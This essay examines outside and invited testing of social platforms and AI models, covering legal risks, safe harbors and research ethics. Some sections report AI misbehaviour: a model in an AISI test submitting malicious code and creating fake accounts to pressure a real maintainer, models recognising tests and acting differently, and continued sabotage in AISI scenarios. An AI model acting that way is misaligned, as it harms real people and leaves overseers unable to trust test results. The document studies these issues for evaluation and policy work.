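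A tester who sees more confidential material may be able to publish less of its evidence. Anthropic gave METR much more internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for a normal test of a model. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that there were redactions and whether they mattered, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for how it weighed that evidence.

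Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under stricter terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had little other confidential evidence that Anthropic could have redacted.

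Invited reviewers can catch mistakes that ordinary customers cannot see. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a small survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

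METR describes its tests of the Claude models as unpaid, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But a group that specialises in testing unreleased models still has another, because it needs companies to keep inviting it. Global Witness, by contrast, can displease TikTok and still open another advertising account, at least until TikTok recognises it.

### Realism and control of harm

Outside auditors usually test the whole product, including the sign-up page, any hidden instructions and the filters. Company staff and invited testers often switch some of these off to learn what the model itself will do. These tests can reveal a weakness that a filter currently hides, but they don't measure how often a customer would encounter it.

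A company can keep a dangerous test away from the public by running it in a closed system, whereas an outside ad auditor has to use the real platform and rely on withdrawing the ad in time. The company loses this advantage if its system is not actually closed. Anthropic disclosed that in some of its cybersecurity tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

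In July 2026 a similar problem occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 tried to win a hacking challenge by attacking software that real people maintained. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press a maintainer into accepting it. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

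To make the test more realistic, AISI had given models the internet access that a real attacker would have, which also let them reach real people. It told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI resumed most testing about two months later.

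### When a model recognises the test

Isolating a test from the outside world makes it safer but may also make it easier to recognise. AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

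If a model treats a share *s* of test conversations as tests, and fails at rate *A* in those and rate *B* in the rest, the tester will measure a failure rate of *sA* + (1 − *s*)*B*. Suppose a model fails in 1% of the conversations it treats as tests and 10% of the others. If it treats 40% of the test conversations as tests, the measured rate is 6.4%. If a new version treats 90% of them as tests, the measured rate drops to 1.9%, although ordinary users would still meet failures about 10% of the time. Running more test conversations would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate that users meet.

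The formula applies to internal and outside tests alike. An outsider who chats through the ordinary app may look more like a real user than an automated internal test does, which would lower *s*. But an outsider who works through a list of textbook harmful questions may not look like a real teenager, and usually can't see whether the model has recognized the test. The developer can at least look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning and internal activity.

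For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to score each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. In terms of the formula, Anthropic had published something like *s*, but a reader also needs to know the gap between *A* and *B*.

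A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. This belief may have made its behaviour worse. The model also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much weaker evidence, because the model may act differently with users.

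AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies use a model, so that tests are harder for the model to recognise. In one set of tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might still have recognised them as tests.

### The same system tested from inside and outside

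Few published cases allow a direct comparison between internal and outside results, and none described here involves two parties running exactly the same test. The closest case for a platform is Instagram, where the internal warnings that Reuters saw matched Fairplay's finding that filters for eating-disorder and self-harm content were weak.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Each had invited a competitor to test its models, and a competitor has both the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to want to find them.

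The results mostly agreed with what OpenAI already believed. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Anthropic's tests, like its own, had found OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to be the most robust, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its research priorities. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 did best, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. o4-mini is also a reasoning model, so it was an exception to the pattern, and OpenAI's summary didn't mention it.

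Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that OpenAI had given less attention, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI said these tests helped show whether its models behaved well outside the areas it normally tested. So an outsider's different assumptions can be useful even when the company has more data.

OpenAI's tests of Claude show how an internal test can favour an outsider's model. In one, OpenAI gave the model a rule in a system message, then sent a series of user messages meant to make it break the rule. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3. But human testers had developed those messages by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude unchanged. Attacks designed around Claude might have reversed the ranking. In another test, Claude appeared to resist attacks less well than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI allowed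 for errors by its automatic grader.

Agreement between outside and internal evaluators means less when they share evidence. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and described METR's findings as consistent with this. METR ran a few tests but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and background about earlier models. Its agreement is therefore more a check on Anthropic's reasoning than a second measurement of the risk.

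METR later had much wider access and estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold in its safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate in objecting to that decision. Even a well-informed outside estimate has limited force when the company writes the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

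Anthropic and AISI both studied Mythos 5 after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. To settle this, they would have to compare the models in settings that no model recognised as a test.

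## Does the company have to agree to the test?

In the United States, outside auditors can usually test a platform or an AI model without the company's agreement and without committing a crime. But they usually break a contract, because they accept the company's terms when they open an account. The company can then close the account, cut off other access or sue.

### What the terms forbid

AI developers generally put their rules in two documents, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A usage policy lists what people may not do with the model, including prompting it to give harmful answers. The terms of service are the legal agreement, and anyone who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms. An auditor who tests a chatbot by getting it to write a suicide plan therefore breaks the contract.

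Ad auditors are in the same position, since submitting a prohibited ad breaks the platform's advertising rules. False ages and invented advertisers may also break rules about identity. Even an observational audit can breach a contract. Twitter's terms prohibited "scraping" (generally, using software to copy data from a website) without the company's consent. In *X Corp v Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the Center had agreed to those terms when it opened an account in 2019.

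A company's quickest response is to suspend the account, as YouTube and X did in some of Global Witness's tests. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had the most suspensions. It banned an artist, Reid Southen, twice after he reported that its images copied existing works. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

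People disagree about how much such bans matter. Longpre, Southen and colleagues wrote that suspensions soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars and that companies may also block the researcher's credit card and email address. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a review of requests for exemptions from part of copyright law, objects that they gave no evidence for these costs and that Southen completed his work despite the bans. A ban may only delay a campaign group that needs an account for one afternoon, but it does more damage to a university lab that uses the same model in all its other research.

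### The case for testing without permission

Auditors' most practical argument against asking for consent is that a company that knows about a test can prepare for it, as Meta did with the Japanese regulators. However, this is a reason to hide the date and the account used, and a company can agree to testing without knowing either. It could announce that anyone may test its safeguards within certain limits, then learn who had done so from their reports.

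Auditors also want to be independent, but a company can choose its critics if they need its permission. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing people at OpenAI seemed to help applicants get into its access programmes, and that outsiders sometimes got no answer. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had decided to do safety research, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect sample. But the conflict of interest exists even if every company has behaved well so far. A university or a regulator could give permission instead, removing the company's veto, though a campaign group might struggle to get approval from either.

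The public-interest argument is that users suffer when safeguards fail and have no other way of finding out about the failures. It is strong when the danger is serious, the test is small and the company publishes nothing comparable. Global Witness's election tests meet all three conditions. Neither Meta nor TikTok has disclosed what share of false election ads gets through. The argument is much weaker for an auditor who repeats a known failure to get a more embarrassing screenshot. A charity or a newspaper could run either kind of test, so being one isn't enough to justify testing without the company's consent.

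Mystery shopping, in which someone poses as a customer to check a shop's service, is a precedent for hiding a test from TikTok's moderators but not from the company itself. Supporters of secret tests often make the comparison, but a shop's owner usually hires the mystery shopper, so the company has agreed to the test even though its staff don't know about it.

American fair-housing tests are a better precedent. A Black tester and a white tester separately ask a landlord about the same housing, and nobody asks the landlord's permission. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester who was falsely told that no apartments were available could sue, even if she had expected the lie and never meant to rent. The case supports the idea that deception can be a respectable way to enforce a rule. But it does not give auditors a right to deceive Facebook, because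 Congress had given everyone a legal right to truthful information about housing, and the tester had not accepted terms of service.

### The case against

The simplest objection to testing without the company's consent is that people should keep their agreements. The terms that forbid unwelcome research also forbid harassment and fraud, and users would be worse off if everyone ignored the clauses they disliked. Auditors can reply that nobody negotiated these terms and that a ban on testing protects the company from criticism.

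Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on the term being broken. A ban on collecting strangers' private messages protects those strangers, but a ban on asking a chatbot a forbidden question protects hardly anyone if the tester asks it in a private chat to see whether the chatbot refuses, and keeps the answer private. An auditor who has to break a term should be able to say whom it protects and why the test needed to break it.

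Companies can also complain that auditors waste their reviewers' time. In most ad tests the waste is tiny. If a moderator spent two minutes on each of the 16 Irish ads, the test would have taken up about half an hour of TikTok's staff time. Large automated tests of AI models can be a bigger burden, because every answer uses computing power. The Copyright Office worried that unauthorised research on other people's servers could impose costs that "may not be trivial", and that companies might then offer fewer free or cheap services. An auditor who uses the paid developer interface covers much of this cost, but a lab that ran thousands of prompts through free accounts would not.

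The hardest objection is that real abusers could claim to be researchers. If Meta catches a scammer's fake investment ads, he could say that he was only testing its review system. Longpre and colleagues answer that a company or court can judge testers afterward by their conduct. An honest auditor can produce evidence that a scammer who took money from victims can't: a plan written before the test, records of each submission and proof that they withdrew the ads. They can make the plan more credible by leaving a dated copy with a lawyer or university.

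This answer works for lawsuits, which give everyone time to look at the evidence, but it works badly for suspensions, because a platform has to decide quickly whether to stop an account that is sending it fraudulent ads. Criminals would also pay well for any label that stopped the platform from acting. So the danger of abuse is a good reason to let companies suspend suspicious accounts and correct mistakes later, but a weak reason to let them sue honest testers.

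### The safe harbors proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several promised not to pursue good-faith hackers, but these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and did not protect someone who showed that a model would write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also kept the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The team found an appeals process for suspended users at only three of the seven companies. After OpenAI read a draft of the paper, it extended its promise to academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear.

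One proposal asks companies to make two separate commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who did good-faith research and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their testing as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive any terms that forbade it. The company could not decide alone whether research met these conditions, as Meta and Anthropic did. The promise would not protect anyone from prosecution, which matters because some images are illegal to generate even in a test.

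A company could keep that promise and still end a project by closing the researcher's account. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to do this. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers in advance and give them access under its own name. Alternatively, the company could run an open appeals process and reinstate researchers it had suspended by mistake.

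For an outside adversarial audit, appeals are much better than advance approval. Advance approval would let the company trace each request to the organisation that had vouched for the tester, so the test would no longer be a surprise. Protected accounts would also be useless for studying suspensions, one of the safeguards that ad auditors test. If X had exempted Global Witness's account from suspension in the Irish test, nobody would have learned how X treats an unknown advertiser who submits false election ads.

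In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. That period comes from software security. Global Witness tested TikTok a few weeks before an election, so a 90-day wait would have kept it from publishing the details until after the vote.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the paper, urges policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority. Without a law, each company decides whether to offer one.

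### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow now

Both companies invite outsiders to report flaws, but neither gives the public clear general permission to test how its models behave. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is for security researchers who find vulnerabilities in its systems. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, these researchers may do only what they need to prove a vulnerability exists, and may not reveal it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

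Attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks, fall outside that arrangement. In a policy on HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, Anthropic puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope and asks people to report them by email instead. It keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, the same power that Longpre and colleagues objected to in 2024. Anthropic also pays selected researchers through private programmes to look for weaknesses in its models. It accepts reports of jailbreaks from ordinary users too, but accepting a report is not a promise to take no action against the sender's account.

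OpenAI similarly encourages "hackers acting in good faith" to report security flaws and rewards some of them. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets applicants to a network of outside red-teamers and commissions them to test its models, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Neither company answered CyberScoop's questions.

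A group that wants to know whether ChatGPT protects 13-year-olds can apply to OpenAI, and if OpenAI accepts, the work becomes invited external testing. Otherwise the group can go ahead without clear permission, as CCDH did.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies could make to AI researchers (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne offers it to its customers, who can choose whether to adopt it. It protects researchers only once the company that owns the system adopts it. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that had adopted the safe harbor.

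Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company treats good-faith AI research as authorised and gives it a limited exemption from terms that would get in the way. The company agrees not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else sues them, the company will confirm on request that they acted in good faith, as far as it has the information.

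The definition of good-faith research is wider than the one in most security policies. It includes testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability, so it could cover testing whether a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice. Researchers must avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve safety or security. Withholding findings until the company pays may count as bad faith.

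The promise has several gaps for outside auditors:

- it does not mention account suspensions, so a company could honour it and still ban the tester;
- it covers research that the tester reports to the company while the programme is active, which may exclude someone who only publishes;
- it covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a firm that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can't authorise tests of that model;
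- it asks researchers to contact the company before doing anything that the policy may not cover, which could give away a secret test.

The promise may also not cover a test of ad review, because human moderators, who are not AI systems, can overrule the software that flags many ads.

HackerOne's customer guidance, *Safe Harbor*, recommends that researchers and the company agree on what counts as good faith, and turn to accepted best practice if they can't. It also says the company should not withdraw protection afterwards. These terms are better than "sole discretion", but they appear only in the guidance, not in the short statement itself. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change which systems are in a company's programme.

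HackerOne sells AI red-teaming and bug bounties, in which companies pay people who find flaws, so it profits when more companies invite testing. Its settings menu marks the safe harbor, a written commitment not to sue, as recommended, and it tells customers that researchers may prefer programmes that display the safe harbor badge. The commitment is useful despite HackerOne's commercial interest, but it was designed for people who report flaws to the company, and many outside auditors intend to publish them.

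### When a broken term becomes a crime

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and it allows companies to sue. For years researchers worried that using a false name on a website might break this law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking the sites' terms would not violate the Act. The following year, the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain.

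Under a May 2022 policy in the Department of Justice's manual, federal prosecutors should decline a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. This means that someone tested for a "security flaw or vulnerability", tried to avoid harm and used the results mainly to make such systems safer. Many AI audits may not qualify. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". If a chatbot helps a teenager starve herself, that is a serious fault, but a prosecutor might not consider it a security flaw.

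Another part of the policy helps auditors more, and it doesn't depend on their motives. The department will not prosecute someone for exceeding authorised access merely because they broke the terms of a website open to the public. Its examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites and using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. Auditors do something very similar when they invent an advertiser or pose as a 13-year-old.

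A company can remove much of this protection by telling auditors in writing to stop. If the message is clear and the auditors receive and understand it, the department will treat any later access as unauthorised. An auditor who opens a new account after such a message takes a much greater risk than one who opened the first account under a false name.

The policy is also only guidance to federal prosecutors. The department can change it, defendants can't enforce it in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy doesn't affect lawsuits by companies.

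Those lawsuits may be getting harder to win. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's AI tool from buying things on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws. That case was about shopping, and a case against an auditor could depend on different facts.

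### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Some researchers feared that it might apply to jailbreaks. An industry group called the Hacking Policy Council and several academics asked for an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy.

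In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Most of the Register's reasons nevertheless help researchers.

She concluded that section 1201 probably does not apply to the research they had described. A person who opens a new account has valid login details, so they haven't broken through the login system, even if they break the terms of service. A model's safeguards don't work like a lock either, because nobody needs a key or password to get past them. An almost endless variety of ordinary prompts can get past them, and a jailbreak prompt goes through the same processing as any other prompt.

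The Register also thought an exemption would not solve the researchers' main problem, because a company controls its own servers and can suspend an account regardless of what copyright law allows. An unnecessary exemption might even do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal. She stressed that she did not condone breaking terms of service.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these requests, agreed with most of this analysis but supported an exemption. It thought someone who used a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could be breaking section 1201. It also gave more weight than the Register did to academics who said the law discouraged them. The Register replied that they had not named one project that anyone had dropped because of it. Such examples are hard to find because abandoned projects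 leave few records. However, she could point to several published jailbreak studies that had evidently gone ahead.

Her reasoning makes a copyright claim against an ordinary prompt-based audit look weak, though a court could disagree. The U.S. Copyright Office has begun work on the next exemptions, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

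Facebook's best-known action against auditors concerned a publicly available tool, not a secret test. In 2020, researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers could install to share the political ads they saw on Facebook. It also collected Facebook's explanation of why each person had seen an ad, which the public Ad Library did not contain. Facebook told the researchers to stop that October, shortly before the presidential election.

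In August 2021 Facebook disabled the personal accounts of several people on the project, including Laura Edelson, who later oversaw the review of the Instagram audit. It also cut off the team's other access to its data. The company said the extension collected information without permission and put people's privacy at risk, and cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

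Privacy was a fair reason to examine the extension, since volunteers could consent for themselves but not for other people whose details it might collect. But privacy doesn't explain why the researchers also had to lose access to the Ad Library's data. The case shows the limits of a legal safe harbor, because Facebook could stop much of the team's work by closing accounts, without having to sue.

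### X's lawsuits

In July 2023, X sued CCDH, which had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. According to EFF, a digital rights group that supported CCDH in the case, X claimed that CCDH had broken the terms of service and unlawfully scraped data for a "scare campaign" that drove advertisers away. The reports were observational, so CCDH had not sent X anything that X's rules prohibited.

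Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. Reuters' *Musk’s X Corp appeals dismissal of lawsuit against anti-hate group* reports that he found it "evident" that X was trying to silence and punish its critics. He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly throw out weak lawsuits aimed at people's speech.

The dispute over damages matters to any auditor who breaks terms of service. Scraping some posts costs a platform very little. X wanted CCDH to pay for the advertising it had lost, but advertisers had reacted to what CCDH published, not to how it gathered the data. Food Lion, a supermarket chain, had the same problem after ABC reporters used false job applications to get hired and filmed secretly in its stores. In 1999 a federal appeals court left the company with two dollars in damages for trespass and disloyalty, and refused compensation for the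 effects of the broadcast because Food Lion had not met the stricter requirements of a defamation claim.

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where EFF and other civil liberties groups filed a brief for CCDH arguing that journalists and researchers depend on scraping. At a hearing in the autumn of 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of X's case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that X could hold the defendants liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their decisions, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

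Even if CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years defending itself. The next auditor could find it harder to get a case dismissed early. Since October 2025, a defendant in the Ninth Circuit who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*). CCDH won its motion, but a group that lost one might have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court reviewed the ruling.

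X has also sued Media Matters, an American campaign group, over a study that was closer to an adversarial audit. Media Matters used a test account to show major companies' ads appearing beside extremist posts. X accused it of defamation, arguing that it had manipulated the account to produce pairings real users would almost never see. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that X pursued claims in several places for 15 months before Media Matters tried to have them all heard in San Francisco.

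A defamation claim, unlike one for breach of contract, depends on whether the published statements were false. X complained partly about what the study implied, since a real screenshot can still mislead readers about how often something happens. An auditor who reports how they set up the account, how many attempts they made and how many failed can more easily answer such a claim.

### European rules on access to data

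Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to provide data to vetted researchers who study serious risks to the public, such as threats to elections. American law gives researchers no such right. A national regulator, rather than the platform, decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

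Article 40 also gives qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofit groups, access to a platform's public data. This right can override a company's terms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act. One was obstructing this kind of research, partly through terms that barred eligible researchers from scraping public data.

Neither right protects a deceptive test. Article 40 covers access to data a platform holds, and does not authorize anyone to submit false ads, invent an advertiser or pose as a teenager. Someone who does these things in Europe still has to consider the platform's terms and each country's laws on contracts, fraud and computer misuse. Article 40 also does not cover many AI models, because it applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines.

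Vetted access could still answer questions that a secret test can't. A researcher could ask TikTok how many election ads it rejected, how many it removed after approval and how many people saw those ads before they were removed. The company would know what the researcher was looking for, but altering records of past decisions would be much harder than preparing for 16 new ads.

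## Do reviewers and users have to consent?

An audit also affects people outside the company that owns the safeguard. A paid reviewer may have to read the forbidden material. If volunteers maintain the system, a test uses time they donate. Users may come across anything that gets through.

Auditors can seldom ask reviewers and users for consent first without spoiling the test, which raises the question of what should replace it. Three university teams handled this differently. A team at Clemson got a waiver from an ethics board in advance, a team at Minnesota went to its board only after critics complained, and a team at Zurich did not follow its committee's advice.

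### Voice apps and paid reviewers

Amazon and Google let outside developers write apps for their voice assistants, Alexa and Google Assistant. Both companies check an app before it enters the store, a step they call certification. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested this step from April 2019 to July 2020 with apps that each broke one of 55 rules on content or privacy. Some apps made hateful or false statements, and others told interactive stories and asked children for their names. Five security researchers confirmed that each app broke a rule.

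Amazon certified all 234 of the apps it received, about half of which were for children. It certified 193 (82%) at the first attempt and the other 41 after the researchers made the violations harder to find and resubmitted the apps. The researchers did the same with Google, which certified 148 of 381 (39%). Google was stricter with children's apps, certifying 24% of them compared with 52% of the others.

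The researchers could not tell whether software or people did the certifying, so they prepared for people. They followed the principles of *The Menlo Report*, obtained approval from Clemson's IRB, and sought a waiver of consent for any human reviewers on four grounds:

- they were not studying any particular reviewer, and did not know who the reviewers were or how to contact them;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, because knowing about the test could change the results;
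- the study would benefit a great many customers at minimal risk to the reviewers;
- the team had taken active steps to reduce that risk.

These grounds address the Common Rule's conditions on risk and practicability, but not its condition about informing people afterwards.

The team classed 29 of the rules as high-risk because breaking them involved offensive content or could expose personal information. Before an app broke a high-risk content rule, users heard a warning that policy-violating test content was coming and instructions for stopping the app. Once a company had certified an app, the team removed the forbidden content and left the harmless version in the store for a few days to see whether anyone used it. The team also deleted any data the apps had collected.

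Cheng and colleagues report that usage figures confirmed the apps had affected no real users, but also showed that users had enabled a few of them in those few days. The researchers admit that users would have been at risk if the team had not removed the violations in time. Unlike a scheduled ad, a voice app becomes public once it passes certification, so protecting users depended on how fast the team acted. The spoken warning added little protection in a children's app, since a small child might not understand it.

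The warning also interfered with the test. Google turned down some apps because they appeared to be tests, and asked for a more complete version. Those refusals show only that someone noticed the warning, so counting them as detections of forbidden content would make Google's review look stricter than it was. Amazon certified apps with the same kind of warning. Auditors who warn reviewers should count such refusals separately, as they should with account suspensions.

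The researchers later concluded that people did much of Amazon's certification. They cited inconsistent decisions and the hours at which more than 190 feedback emails arrived, in *Experiment Results*, a page on the project's website. They suggested that the reviewers were an outsourced team, probably in Asia, and accused the team of negligence and of not fully knowing Amazon's rules. They named nobody. But they had justified the waiver partly by saying that they were not studying any particular reviewer, and then published criticism of a small group of workers who had no chance to reply.

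Some apps had also recorded full names that a reviewer or a testing program typed in. The names were probably invented, and the researchers deleted them, but the researchers could not have known in advance what a reviewer would enter. An auditor who tests a rule about personal data should plan for the possibility that the first data collected will be a reviewer's.

### Faulty patches and the Linux maintainers

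In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the review system for the kernel, the core of the free operating system Linux. No single company runs this system, and the kernel takes contributions from the public. A contributor emails a proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list. The developers who maintain that part of the kernel then discuss it and accept or reject it.

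Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether someone could get a security flaw into the Linux kernel by hiding it in a patch that looked helpful. They sent patches under two invented names, one of them "James Bond". The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board (2021), a group of senior kernel developers known as the TAB, later pointed out that using false names broke the project's rules. Contributors have to agree to a legal statement about the code they send, and the researchers had agreed to it under the invented names.

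The researchers had not asked an ethics board before they ran the study. In a clarification that December, quoted by The Hacker News (2021), they wrote that "we honestly did not think this is human research". By then a leading security conference had accepted their paper and other researchers had complained about it. Minnesota's ethics board (IRB) looked at the study only then, about four months after the last patch, and decided that it was not human research.

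The dispute grew in April 2021, when a Minnesota researcher sent several poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, thought they were part of the same experiment and said Linux should reject all contributions from the university. Heimdahl and Terveen (2021), who led the computer science department, wrote that they had learned the details of the research only that day. They suspended it.

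Kernel developers then checked 435 changes they had already accepted from people connected with the university and found that 349 were correct. The TAB thanked 85 developers for this work, according to David Wheeler, a commenter on the news site LWN. The April patches turned out to be honest attempts to fix bugs, so Minnesota researchers who had deceived nobody also came under suspicion. Pavel Machek, a kernel developer, asked whether the Linux side owed an apology too, because Kroah-Hartman had written that the university's changes were in "bad faith". Kees Cook (2021), a TAB member, agreed that the wording could have been better but left any apology to Kroah-Hartman.

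The researchers apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). Kroah-Hartman would not accept the apology until the university had taken specific steps, according to Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. Two days after the letter, the researchers withdrew the paper, and the next day they published details of their patches. In May, Cook thanked the university for a further apology and for its earlier bug fixes.

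### Did a bad patch get past the reviewers?

Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that the Minnesota team originally claimed success. The TAB concluded instead that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. Its members were judging their own project's work, but the university confirmed the findings in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021).

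The researchers had sent five patches under the false names. One was an honest bug fix sent from the wrong account. Of the four study patches, three contained real errors and never entered the kernel. A maintainer accepted the other, which the researchers had meant to be faulty but which was valid because they had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. The TAB could not explain why their paper called the change incorrect. The university's statement that reviewers had stopped all four patches is therefore slightly wrong, though no harmful patch got through.

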